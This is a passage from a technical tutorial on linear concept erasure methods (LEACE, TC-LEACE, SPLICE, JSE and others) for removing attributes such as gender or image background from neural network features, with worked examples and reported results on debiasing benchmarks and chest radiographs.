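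*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) extends the idea to attributes with several values. Its method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), puts the covariance vectors side by side in a matrix and applies a singular value decomposition to get perpendicular directions in feature space, ordered by how strongly they covary with the attribute. SAL removes the first k. If k equals the rank of the matrix, Pg = 0 for every value of the attribute and the features are linearly guarded. With a smaller k, some linear information can remain. For a two-valued attribute, SAL and mean projection are the same method.

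In the GloVe experiment, removing one direction had no effect on gender accuracy, while removing two reduced it to 50.2%. In theory, removing one should be enough. The most likely explanation is that the calculation didn't subtract the mean from the features, which adds a second direction. This mistake is easy to make when implementing any of these methods.

### LEACE

Mean projection and SAL remove the right directions, but they use an orthogonal projection, which moves each vector along g to the nearest point with no component in that direction. This is the smallest possible change for a single vector and a fixed destination. However, linear guardedness only requires Pg = 0, which doesn't determine where the erased vectors should end up, and a different destination can make the average change smaller.

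LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the matrix with the smallest expected squared change among all those with Pg = 0. Its formula is

r(x) = x − S⁻¹QS(x − μ), with S = Σ^(−1/2),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the direction Sg. If some features are exact combinations of others, S has no inverse and a pseudo-inverse takes its place. The calculation has three stages. Multiplying by S *whitens* the features, so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. In these coordinates an orthogonal projection away from Sg removes the attribute. Multiplying by S⁻¹ then restores the original scales and correlations as far as possible.

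For a two-valued attribute, the matrix simplifies to

P = I − g gᵀΣ⁻¹ / (gᵀΣ⁻¹g).

The term gᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) in this form is, up to scale, the best linear regression estimate of the attribute. LEACE uses this estimate to set how far a vector moves and the difference between the means to set the direction. INLP uses the regression direction for both, and mean projection uses the mean difference for both.

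In the earlier two-feature example, Σ = diag(4, 1) and g is proportional to (1, 1). Whitening halves the first feature, which turns (1, 1) into (0.5, 1). The orthogonal projection that removes this direction is [[0.8, −0.4], [−0.4, 0.2]]. Halving the first input before this projection and doubling the first output after it gives the LEACE matrix in the table. Mean projection gives the other matrix.

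| | Matrix P | Applied to (1, 1) | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.2, 0.2]] | (0.8 − 0.8, −0.2 + 0.2) = (0, 0) | 1.6 |
| Orthogonal projection | [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]] | (0.5 − 0.5, −0.5 + 0.5) = (0, 0) | 2.5 |

The values in the last column follow from what each method subtracts from the two features, x₁ and x₂, measured from their means. LEACE subtracts 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ from both, which has variance 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8, so the total over the two features is 1.6. The orthogonal projection subtracts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ from both, which has variance 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25, so the total is 2.5. LEACE makes a smaller change on average because it relies mainly on the second feature, where the attribute accounts for more of the variation.

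LEACE can rebuild part of what it erases, as an example from Belrose and colleagues shows. In the example, the first feature is unrelated to the attribute, and the second equals the first plus the attribute. An orthogonal projection sets the second feature to zero, whereas LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first, which results in half the expected squared change.

LEACE changes the features less on average than an orthogonal projection does, but it can lengthen individual vectors, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the worked example, it turns (1, −1), with length 1.41, into (1.6, −0.4), with length 1.65. This is harmless in a single layer before the final one, but when Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the vectors in some models grew until the outputs broke down. Blending the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one fixed this, and the blend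 still satisfies Pg = 0.

### Results on biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the biographies with BERT features. It was the only method to reduce gender prediction to chance with a small change to the features, although R-LACE came close. It was also about 100 times faster. With the original final layer, occupation accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the recognition gap shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women dropped from 0.867 to 0.392. Retraining the final layer on the erased features raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction.

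These results are good, but they don't show that the worst-served group gained. A recognition gap also shrinks when the classifier gets worse for the better-served gender, and the papers on these methods report averages over occupations instead of each group's accuracy. The starting gaps range from 0.145 to 0.198, so comparisons between methods are reliable only within one paper.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence that the smaller change matters. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of several language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Some increase is expected because a language model needs information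 about parts of speech. But both erasers remove the same directions, so the additional loss with SAL must come from how it alters the rest of the features.

### Damage to the features that carry the label

The most serious criticism of these methods concerns cases where the label and attribute are correlated, which is when debiasing is needed. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for the attribute often uses features that belong to the label.

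Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe trained to predict the attribute can give weight to the label's features even when the attribute's own features predict it perfectly. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If the label's features happen to separate those nearest examples by attribute, giving those features some weight widens the margin and tilts the probe's direction towards the label. Logistic regression on separable data tends towards the same maximum-margin solution if training continues long enough.

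When INLP projects along a slanted direction, it mixes the two kinds of feature, and later rounds cannot separate them. Each further round also shortens the feature vectors, until nothing is left.

To test this, they applied INLP to classifiers that did not need fixing. They trained each one only on examples with a single value of the attribute, so the attribute could not help it predict the label, and kept its final layer unchanged. An ideal eraser would not change such a classifier's predictions. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "nobody" as the attribute. Two others used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the attribute, and a fourth used artificial text.

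On the contradiction task, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation between label and attribute except zero. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. On the artificial text, it fell to 50% in every case, and fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On the artificial text, where the label and attribute agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to fall in the seventh round. By then, INLP had made a previously clean classifier depend on the attribute, and changing only the attribute shifted its predicted probability by about 25 points.

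Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method based on a probe will fail in similar ways. Later methods address half of their criticism by keeping the features from shrinking to nothing. For a two-valued attribute, R-LACE at rank 1, mean projection, full-rank SAL and LEACE all remove a single direction and then stop. *Shielded Representations* (2023) avoids the shrinking by following the gradients of a nonlinear probe, but the conjecture still applies to it because it depends on a probe.

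The slant is harder to avoid because the difference between the means slants too. Suppose one feature, x₁, is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and another, x₂, is +1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land. If the two kinds of bird are equally common, and bird and background agree 95% of the time, the features' covariance with the background is proportional to (0.9, 1), almost halfway between the two features. LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ − 0.9x₂, 0).

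A final layer that used only the first feature gave 1 for a waterbird on either background before erasure. It now gives 0.1 for a waterbird on water and 1.9 for a waterbird on land. The classifications are still correct in this noiseless example, but the score depends on the background, and a little noise would cause errors on the most common images. Mean projection gives the same scores multiplied by 0.55. Both methods fail Kumar and colleagues' test, which requires that a classifier that doesn't use the spurious attribute still not use it after erasure.

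In its biography experiment, *Null It Out* used a partial remedy, training each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen class, where label and attribute cannot be correlated. Label-conditional erasure applies the same idea to covariances, while SPLICE, from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), keeps the covariance between features and label fixed. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) disentangled the attribute from the task before applying existing erasers, and worst-group accuracy rose by about 22 points on average with a similar amount of attribute information left.

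### How much data the fit needs

Linear guardedness holds exactly on the examples used for fitting, because P makes the measured covariance between their features and the attribute zero. The true covariance differs slightly from the measured one, so some linear information about the attribute remains in new examples.

Suppose the d features are whitened, so that each has variance 1 and none are correlated. With n fitting examples, the measured covariance of each feature with the attribute z has a random error with variance of about Var(z)/n. Over all d features, the squared errors add up to about d·Var(z)/n. After erasure, a linear predictor with unlimited new data could therefore still explain roughly a fraction d/n of the attribute's variance, as long as that ratio is small.

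If the two attribute values are equally common and the features are normally distributed, this share translates into accuracy as follows.

| Fitting examples per feature | Variance still explained | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 63% |
| 100 | 1% | about 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 51% |

By this measure, the biographies have plenty of data, with about 256,000 training examples for BERT's 768 features, or 333 per feature. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images for a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, or 2.3 per feature. The approximation no longer holds at such a low ratio, but an eraser fitted on those images could leave much of the background readable in new ones. With fewer examples than features, a regression can usually reproduce the attribute perfectly on the fitting data from noise alone, so the whitening step in LEACE becomes unreliable. Reducing the number of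 features first helps. For example, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues kept only the 300 directions with the most variance before running R-LACE on BERT.

The ratio d/n describes the strongest possible linear predictor. A probe with limited training data cannot exploit hundreds of faint signals, and an existing final layer was never fitted to them. This may be why Shao and colleagues found that SAL works with relatively few attribute labels. Still, the residue can be detectable in practice. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.577 after LEACE with true attribute labels on a trilingual document collection. AUC is the probability that a predictor correctly ranks a random pair of examples with different attribute values, so 0.5 would be chance. The excess could come from finite samples or from a difference between the fitting and test data.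 Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues warn that the fitting sample has to be large and come from the same distribution as the data the classifier will be used on.

For the check in the fifth step, the probe needs its own training examples, separate from those used to fit the eraser, and a third set for testing. A linear probe trained on the erased fitting data will not find the attribute, however poor the eraser is, because the fit removed exactly the covariance that the probe would use. The probe should also run separately within each class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes two data sets on which LEACE passed the usual check, with a probe doing no better than chance. A conditional test, which does not count what permitted information already reveals, still recovered the attribute with an AUC of 0.77 on one and 0.86 to 0.90 on the other.

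## Choosing what to erase when attribute and label are correlated

Every eraser described so far aims for *global erasure*, which removes the features' covariance with the attribute over the whole population. When attribute and label are correlated, some of that covariance exists only because of the label, and removing it can make a classifier fail on the largest groups. *Label-conditional erasure* removes only the association between features and attribute that remains among examples with the same label.

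### How global erasure overshoots

The earlier example with a bird feature and a background feature shows how much this can reduce accuracy once we add noise to both features. As before, the label y (+1 for a waterbird) and the attribute z (+1 for a water background) each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and they agree in 95% of cases. The two features are now x₁ = y + e₁ and x₂ = z + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent normal noise with variance 1.

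The average of yz is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the features have covariance (1, 0.9) with the label and (0.9, 1) with the attribute. Each feature has variance 2, and the covariance between the two features is 0.9.

Without erasure, linear regression on the label gives weights proportional to (1.19, 0.9), which is equivalent to the score x₁ + 0.756x₂. No other linear rule has a noticeably higher average accuracy. The noise in this score has standard deviation √(1 + 0.756²) = 1.254. A waterbird on water scores 1.756 on average, so the classifier is right with probability Φ(1.756/1.254) = 91.9%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A waterbird on land scores 0.244 on average, so the accuracy is Φ(0.244/1.254) = 57.7%. The accuracies for landbirds are the same with land and water swapped. The average accuracy is 0.95 × 91.9 + 0.05 × 57.7 = 90.2%.

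Global erasure must map the direction (0.9, 1) to zero. Up to scale, the only linear score left is x₁ − 0.9x₂, whose covariance with the attribute is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Refitting the final layer can rescale this score but not replace it. The score's noise has standard deviation √(1 + 0.81) = 1.345. A waterbird on water now scores 0.1 on average, so accuracy for this group is Φ(0.1/1.345) = 53.0%. A waterbird on land scores 1.9 on average, which gives an accuracy of Φ(1.9/1.345) = 92.1%.

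Label-conditional erasure uses covariances within a class. Among waterbirds, y is constant, so x₁ varies only through noise and has no covariance with the background. The covariance of x₂ with the background is the variance of z among waterbirds, 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Erasure therefore removes x₂ and leaves x₁, which predicts the label correctly with probability Φ(1) = 84.1% in every group.

| | Groups where bird and background match (95% of cases) | Groups where they differ (5%) | Average over this mix |
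|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 91.9% | 57.7% | 90.2% |
| Global erasure | 53.0% | 92.1% | 54.9% |
| Label-conditional erasure | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

After global erasure, the classifier performs worst on the largest groups, and worse than it did on the smallest groups before erasure. It still depends on the background, but in the opposite direction. Linear guardedness requires the average score to be the same over water and over land. Because most images with water show waterbirds, a score that depended only on the bird would be higher on average over water, so the eraser has to subtract from the score whenever it detects water.

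Overshooting can also happen when the correlation is weaker. If bird and background agree in 75% of cases, global erasure lowers worst-group accuracy from 75.4% to 67.3%.

The same reversal occurs with real images. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of correlation between bird and background. They applied erasers to its features, trained a new linear classifier on the erased features, and tested it on images in which bird and background were unrelated.

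| Training images in which the bird matches the background | Worst-group accuracy, no erasure | Worst-group accuracy, LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.3% | 87.6% |
| 60% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 70% | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| 80% | 81.7% | 73.7% |
| 90% | 72.4% | 61.1% |

From 70% upwards, LEACE reduced worst-group accuracy. At 90%, accuracy after LEACE was 61.1% and 78.6% in the two groups where bird and background match, and 91.1% and 95.4% in the two where they differ. Without erasure, accuracy was higher in the matching groups, at 98.4% and 92.0%. R-LACE and INLP produced the same pattern. On CelebA at 90%, LEACE raised worst-group accuracy slightly, from 55.3% to 59.6%, but lowered average accuracy on the balanced test set from 78.9% to 73.5%.

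### Why both targets cannot hold at once

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* traces the problem to a decomposition of the covariance that global erasure removes. Code y and z as 0 or 1, and let q be the share of examples with y = 1. Let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares with z = 1 among examples with y = 1 and y = 0. For the same two sets of examples, let m₁ and m₀ be the mean features, and c₁ and c₀ the features' covariances with z. Then

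Cov(x, z) = (1−q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1−q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

The terms with c₀ and c₁ measure the association within each label. The last term arises through the label, because waterbirds have different features from landbirds and also appear more often on water. In the two-feature example, with its ±1 coding, the covariance (0.9, 1) splits into (0, 0.19) within labels and (0.9, 0.81) through the label. Global erasure removes the sum, most of which is information about the bird.

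If label and attribute are associated, an eraser that preserves any linear signal about the label cannot achieve linear guardedness both globally and within each label. The decomposition also holds for erased features. If both kinds of guardedness held, the left side would be zero, and so would c₀ and c₁, which leaves (ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀) = 0. Since the association makes ρ₁ differ from ρ₀, the two labels would have the same mean features, and no linear model could predict the label better than a constant guess.

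The same conflict arises with more powerful erasers. Even if the erased features were fully independent of the attribute, any score computed from them that carried information about the label would still depend on the attribute among examples with the same label. In research on fair classification, *demographic parity* means that a classifier gives each answer equally often whatever the attribute, and *equalized odds* means that it does so among examples with the same label. Global and label-conditional guardedness are their respective linear counterparts for features.

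Global guardedness can also miss an attribute that is unrelated to the label. For example, a water background might raise some feature for waterbirds and lower it equally for landbirds. If the two labels are equally common, the within-label covariances cancel, so the global covariance is zero and LEACE removes nothing. The background is still easy to predict from that feature among birds of either type.

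### Erasing within each label

TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), the method proposed in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, removes c₀ and c₁ instead of their combination with the label's own signal. Its formula is

r(x) = x − S⁻¹QS(x − μ), with S = Σ^(−1/2),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by Sc₀ and Sc₁. LEACE has the same formula with a projection onto the single direction of the global covariance. TC-LEACE removes two directions if c₀ and c₁ point different ways and one if they are parallel. Among affine maps that make both within-label covariances zero, it has the smallest expected squared change. The covariance with the attribute that remains is (ρ₁ − ρ₀) times the erased features' covariance with the label, which is exactly what the correlation between label and attribute implies.

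In the two-feature example, the formula leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with 0.45x₁. The original final layer then reaches 84.1% accuracy in every group without refitting.

Fitting TC-LEACE requires both y and z for the sample, but the result is a single matrix and vector that can be applied to new inputs without either. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) had already erased within labels in a system that sends image features over a noisy channel. It fitted a separate LEACE matrix for each label, refitted the matrices every five passes during training, and used the classifier's first guess at the label to choose among them. Choosing the matrix this way is risky when repairing a biased classifier, because the first guess may depend on the attribute, in which case a waterbird on land would often get the landbirds'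 matrix.

The main practical weakness of label-conditional erasure is that it needs examples in every group. In the Waterbirds training set, the within-label direction for waterbirds depends on just 56 images of waterbirds on a land background, so reducing the number of features beforehand is even more important than it is for LEACE.

The decomposition also suggests a simpler approximation, weighting the fitting examples so that all four groups count equally. Label and attribute are then uncorrelated in the weighted sample, so the term through the label disappears and ordinary LEACE removes the average of the two within-label covariances. This erases only one direction, but it leaves some within-label covariance where c₀ and c₁ differ, and it still relies on the same few rare examples.

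### Chest radiographs

The most realistic test in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The label is pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and can make it collapse. The attribute is a chest tube, a common treatment for pneumothorax. Of the 3,196 images with pneumothorax, 1,253 show a tube, while only 170 images show a tube without pneumothorax. A classifier that relies on tubes would find patients already receiving treatment and could miss those who are not.

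The researchers took features from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest radiographs. In every data split, no patient had images in both the training and test sets. They measured pneumothorax detection by AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a random image with the condition scores higher than a random image without it. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on a threshold or on how common the condition is.

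| AUC on new patients | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Treated cases against images with neither pneumothorax nor tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Untreated cases against the same images | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Chest tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowers the linear model's AUC by 0.176 and TC-LEACE by 0.042, about a quarter as much. Treated cases are easier to detect than untreated ones in the original features but much harder after LEACE, the same reversal as in the two-feature example. TC-LEACE also does better than LEACE on untreated cases, which have no tube for the model to exploit, so its advantage doesn't come only from preserving the shortcut.

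The last row uses the best of several attackers, including nonlinear ones, that are given the diagnosis and used to detect the tube. The tube is almost equally detectable after either eraser. LEACE therefore reduced accuracy more than the other eraser without adding protection among patients with the same diagnosis.

A small neural network trained to detect pneumothorax lost only 0.021 after LEACE, because the information was still there in nonlinear form. This helps little in post-hoc debiasing, where the final layer is usually linear and its performance drops by the full amount.

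The evidence for TC-LEACE is weak in the rarest group, images with a tube but no pneumothorax, because the fit had only about 100 of them from which to estimate one direction among 768 features. Among patients without pneumothorax, a linear attacker did somewhat better after TC-LEACE (AUC 0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). The order reversed when the researchers fitted each eraser on the same images they intended to release (0.502 for TC-LEACE, 0.564 for LEACE), so the problem in the main experiment was the small sample.

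### How the cost depends on the correlation

The damage from global erasure can be estimated before erasing anything. Let β be the share of examples with y = 1 among those with z = 1, minus that share among those with z = 0. On the radiographs, β is 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77. Suppose that a linear score is normally distributed with the same spread in each group and separates the two labels by Δ standard deviations when the attribute is held fixed. Global guardedness shifts the scores of the two attribute groups relative to each other, which reduces the separation between positives with the attribute and negatives without it to (1−β)Δ. The separation between positives without the attribute and negatives with it increases to (1+β)Δ, but there are fewer such pairs. The AUC for each kind of pair is Φ(d/√2), where d is its separation.

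At β = 0.77, treated cases keep less than a quarter of their separation from images with neither finding. A version of this calculation that used only the original features predicted that pairs with different attribute values would contribute 0.146 to the loss in AUC. The measured contribution was 0.128.

The researchers then tested weaker correlations on CelebA, using 85 pairs of attributes with one as the label and the other as the attribute to erase. The association ranged from none to β = 0.684, for smiling and high cheekbones. Across these pairs and four image models, the advance estimate of the loss was off by about 0.003 on average.

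In the third of attribute-label pairs with the strongest association, where |β| averaged 0.226, TC-LEACE lost 0.020 to 0.022 less AUC than LEACE on pairs of images with different attribute values, avoiding about two thirds of LEACE's loss. In the middle third, the methods were almost equal. In the weakest third, TC-LEACE was worse by up to 0.0009, probably because it removes two directions and LEACE removes only one.

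Before the experiment, the researchers predicted a smaller loss with TC-LEACE on average over all 85 pairs. The p-values for the four models were between 0.014 and 0.039, but correcting for twelve tests raised them to between 0.056 and 0.109, so the hypothesis failed by the researchers' own rule. In most pairs, the variables were too weakly associated for the theory to predict much benefit, and the analysis by thirds agrees with the theory. However, that analysis was descriptive, and the strongest confirmed result comes from one pair of variables from one hospital.

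### Audits that pass too easily

A common way to check an eraser is to train a linear probe to predict the attribute from the erased features, and accept the eraser if the probe does no better than chance. This check is uninformative when the probe is trained on the same data used to fit the eraser, because the fit has already removed the covariance the probe would need. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, such a probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 for every CelebA pair and every model.

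Testing on new data is better, but a probe fitted to the whole population can still miss information about the attribute that remains within each label. In the two-feature example, the best linear probe predicts a constant even with unlimited data. Yet among waterbirds, the surviving score averages 0.1 on water and 1.9 on land, which separates the backgrounds with an AUC of 0.83.

Another audit compares an attacker who sees only the features with one who knows only the label, but it can miss information about the attribute that remains after erasure. An attacker who knows only each patient's diagnosis can rank patients by how likely they are to have a tube with an AUC of ½ + |β|/2 = 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the features reached 0.804. This lower score doesn't show that the features reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis, because LEACE also makes the diagnosis harder to read,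 which lowers the attacker's overall score even if the tube remains visible among patients with the same diagnosis. Among such patients, an attacker who also knew the diagnosis still reached 0.771.

Eid and colleagues rely on this kind of comparison on CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as the attribute. Their attacker predicted gender with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% achievable from the label alone. They conclude that their features reveal no more about gender than the predicted label does. The result is encouraging but does not prove this, because the attacker might have done better among faces with the same label.

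Whole-population audits can rank erasers in the wrong order. On the radiographs, an attacker with only the features had an AUC of 0.857 after TC-LEACE and 0.804 after LEACE, so TC-LEACE appears to leak more. The difference comes from the link between tube and diagnosis, which TC-LEACE preserves by design.

One correction designed for medical images increased leakage within a diagnosis. It subtracts the average effect of the attribute from every feature vector, which requires knowing z for each image. In the two-feature example, it would turn x₁ into y − 0.9z plus noise, adding background information to a feature that had described only the bird. On the radiographs, it raised a nonlinear attacker's AUC among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944.

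Probing new examples separately within each label avoids these errors. The audit should report the result for each label, since an average can hide a failure in one of them.

### Preserving the label's covariance

SPLICE still aims for global guardedness but adds a constraint to preserve the label's signal. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters require the erased features to have zero covariance with the attribute and the same covariance with the label as before. If g is the features' covariance with the attribute z and h is their covariance with the label y, the eraser's matrix P must satisfy Pg = 0 and Ph = h. SPLICE uses the matrix that meets both conditions with the smallest expected squared change to the features. A solution exists unless g and h are parallel, in which case no matrix can remove one and preserve the other. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters call the method SPLINCE in the conference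 version of their paper.

For a two-valued label and attribute, the solution is

P = I − gvᵀ, with v = Σ⁻¹(g − ah) / (gᵀΣ⁻¹(g − ah)) and a = hᵀΣ⁻¹g / (hᵀΣ⁻¹h).

Like LEACE, SPLICE moves each vector along g. LEACE sets the distance by the best linear estimate of the attribute, while SPLICE uses an estimate v·(x − μ) that has zero covariance with the label, so its edit doesn't change the vectors' covariance with the label.

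In the two-feature example, g = (0.9, 1) and h = (1, 0.9). SPLICE turns x into (5.26, 4.74) times the score x₁ − 0.9x₂, while LEACE turns it into (0.595, −0.45) times the same score. SPLICE restores the covariance with the label to (1, 0.9), but only by magnifying the weak remaining signal along with its noise, which raises the variance of the first feature from 2 to about 55. Because both methods keep only this score, they have the same accuracy, 54.9% on average and 53.0% in the worst group.

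SPLICE can help more when features have hundreds of dimensions. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters varied the correlation between occupation and gender in *Bias in Bios*. As the correlation became strong, SPLICE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than the earlier erasers.

These gains depend on how the final layer is fitted, because SPLICE and LEACE give identical predictions if that layer is refitted without regularisation. On the radiographs, the AUCs of retrained linear models differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods. SPLICE also cannot avoid the conflict between the two targets. It achieves global guardedness and keeps a linear label signal, so it must leave some association with the attribute among examples with the same label.

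### Estimating label and attribute together

Joint subspace estimation (JSE), from Holstege and colleagues, estimates the attribute's directions and the label's directions by training two logistic regressions together, one for each, and requiring their weight vectors to be perpendicular. A direction that helps predict both has to be assigned to one or the other.

A single round can still leave some of the label's signal in the attribute direction. JSE therefore removes the label direction it found from a working copy of the features and fits both regressions again, repeating these steps until it finds no more label directions. The attribute direction from the last round should then be free of the label's signal. JSE removes this direction from the real features and starts again to look for another attribute direction.

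Erasure stops when a direction fails either of two statistical tests. The direction must predict the attribute better than a constant guess does, and it must predict the attribute better than it predicts the label. INLP applies only the first test, so it can keep removing directions that mainly describe the bird. Both tests give weight to all four groups so that the result does not depend only on the large ones.

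On the Waterbirds versions described earlier, worst-group accuracy with JSE stayed between 87.6% and 88.8% at every level of correlation, while with LEACE it fell to 61.1%. On CelebA at 90% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 74.4% with JSE and 59.6% with LEACE. JSE also passed a version of Kumar and colleagues' test of whether erasing an attribute harms a classifier that never used it. The researchers trained a language model only on sentence pairs without a particular punctuation mark and then erased that mark. Only JSE caused no loss of accuracy.

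JSE assumes that the label and attribute directions are perpendicular. They are in the two-feature example, where JSE recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly. It was less successful on BERT trained on sentence pairs in which the punctuation mark was correlated with the label. At 90% correlation, JSE's worst-group accuracy was 63.4%, while with LEACE each of the four groups averaged at least 68%. The researchers suspect that training had mixed the label and punctuation information in BERT.

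Label-conditional covariance does not need this assumption. If the features are ay + bz plus noise that is uncorrelated with z within each label, then among examples with the same label, the covariance between the features and z points along b, whatever the angle between a and b. No study has yet compared JSE directly with TC-LEACE, so the choice between them depends on this difference and on how many examples the rare groups contain.

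### Matching the target to the aim

Label-conditional erasure suits a classifier whose labels are reliable but which performs worse on some examples than on others with the same label. The Waterbirds and radiograph classifiers both fit this description. In Waterbirds, the background doesn't change which label is correct, and the aim is to stop it from affecting the prediction. If the correlation is weak and the rare groups are small, ordinary LEACE may be the better choice, because it estimates only one direction and the weak correlation means it removes little of the label's signal.

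The case for global erasure is strongest when the label itself reflects past discrimination. Suppose a company trains a classifier on its managers' old decisions about which applicants were suitable. Men and women were equally qualified, but the managers accepted 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Label-conditional erasure preserves the part of the features' association with gender that reproduces this gap, as if the gap reflected a real difference between the applicants. Global erasure gives men and women the same average on every linear score. Equalizing the averages was overshooting in the bird example, but here it works against the prejudice in the labels.

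Worst-group accuracy is a poor guide here because it measures agreement with the managers. A correction that treats women more fairly may score worse against their labels. The company would need better evidence, such as a fresh assessment of a sample of applications or the later performance of people it hired. Global erasure is also only a partial remedy, since equal average scores do not guarantee that equal shares of men and women score above the threshold.

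The same equalising effect is harmful when groups really differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that globally erasing race or sex from medical features would also suppress real differences in how common a disease is. What to erase therefore depends on why the label and attribute are correlated, and the features and labels alone cannot show this.

When features are released to other people, the right target depends on what the recipients may know. If they are entitled to the diagnosis, they can already infer something about the treatment from it, and label-conditional erasure limits what more they can learn from the features. If they should learn nothing about the attribute, even through the label, only a global target is suitable, and it lowers accuracy on the label. A label-conditional eraser also works for only one label, so teams that use the same frozen network for different tasks would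 each need their own. A single global eraser could serve them all, but it would remove too much in every task whose label is strongly correlated with the attribute.

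## Keeping, editing or refitting the final layer

An eraser changes the features, but the final layer's weights were fitted to the original features. The simplest option is to keep those weights. The alternatives are to edit them by hand, refit the layer on the erased features, or leave out the eraser and refit the layer on data where the label and attribute are unrelated.

### Keeping the old layer

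Keeping the old final layer requires no labels beyond those used to fit the eraser. A linear eraser can be merged into the layer that follows it, so placing one before a fixed layer is equivalent to editing that layer's weights. But the eraser is computed without using those weights, so the edit may remove information the layer needed.

In the earlier example, one feature, u, describes the bird and is unrelated to the background z, and the other equals u + z. Mean projection turns (u, u + z) into (u, 0), and LEACE turns it into (u, u). If the old layer put all its weight on the second feature, its score is always zero after mean projection. After LEACE, the score is u, which depends only on the bird.

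Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters measured this effect on *Bias in Bios* with all 28 occupations. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the classifier correctly predicts men's and women's occupations.

| Eraser | Accuracy, old layer | Gap, old layer | Accuracy, refitted layer | Gap, refitted layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
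| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLICE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

With the old layer, SAL lowers accuracy by about three points, while LEACE barely lowers it. Refitting removes SAL's disadvantage but also reverses about half of LEACE's reduction in the gap. Belrose and colleagues saw the same effect on a larger scale, where refitting reversed about two thirds of LEACE's reduction. A likely reason is that global erasure leaves some association with gender among people in the same occupation, and a layer refitted on the original skewed data can use it again.

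Refitting a language model's final layer usually takes too much data and computation, so the original layer has to stay. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters erased occupational stereotypes from Llama 2 7B and measured how strongly the model's choice between "he" and "she" followed stereotype or fact (a waitress is a woman by definition). Before erasure, one unit on the factual scale multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7, and the stereotype's multiplier was 3.6. All three erasure methods tested reduced the stereotype's multiplier to between 0.79 and 0.85. The factual multiplier fell to 5.9 with SAL and 12.1 with LEACE, but rose to 24.3 with SPLICE.

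### When the choice of eraser stops mattering

A theorem by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters explains why the refitted columns in the table are nearly identical. If two erasers remove the same directions, refitting a linear final layer without regularisation gives exactly the same predictions with either one. The theorem applies to any model that depends on the features only through a weighted sum, such as linear or logistic regression, provided the loss has a unique minimum.

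Let A and B be two projection matrices that send the same directions to zero, and assume the features x have mean zero. A sends x − Ax to zero, because A(x − Ax) = Ax − Ax = 0. B must also send it to zero, so B(Ax) = Bx. Anyone who has Ax can therefore calculate Bx, and the same argument works in reverse.

Any score θ·Bx is therefore also a score on the other features, with weights Bᵀθ, because θ·Bx = θ·B(Ax) = (Bᵀθ)·Ax. So both refits choose from the same set of scoring rules. An unregularised loss depends only on the scores, so both refits find the same best rule.

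In the bird example, suppose the best prediction of the label from u is βu. A refit on (u, 0) puts weight β on the first feature. A refit on (u, u) can split β between the two features in any way and still predicts βu.

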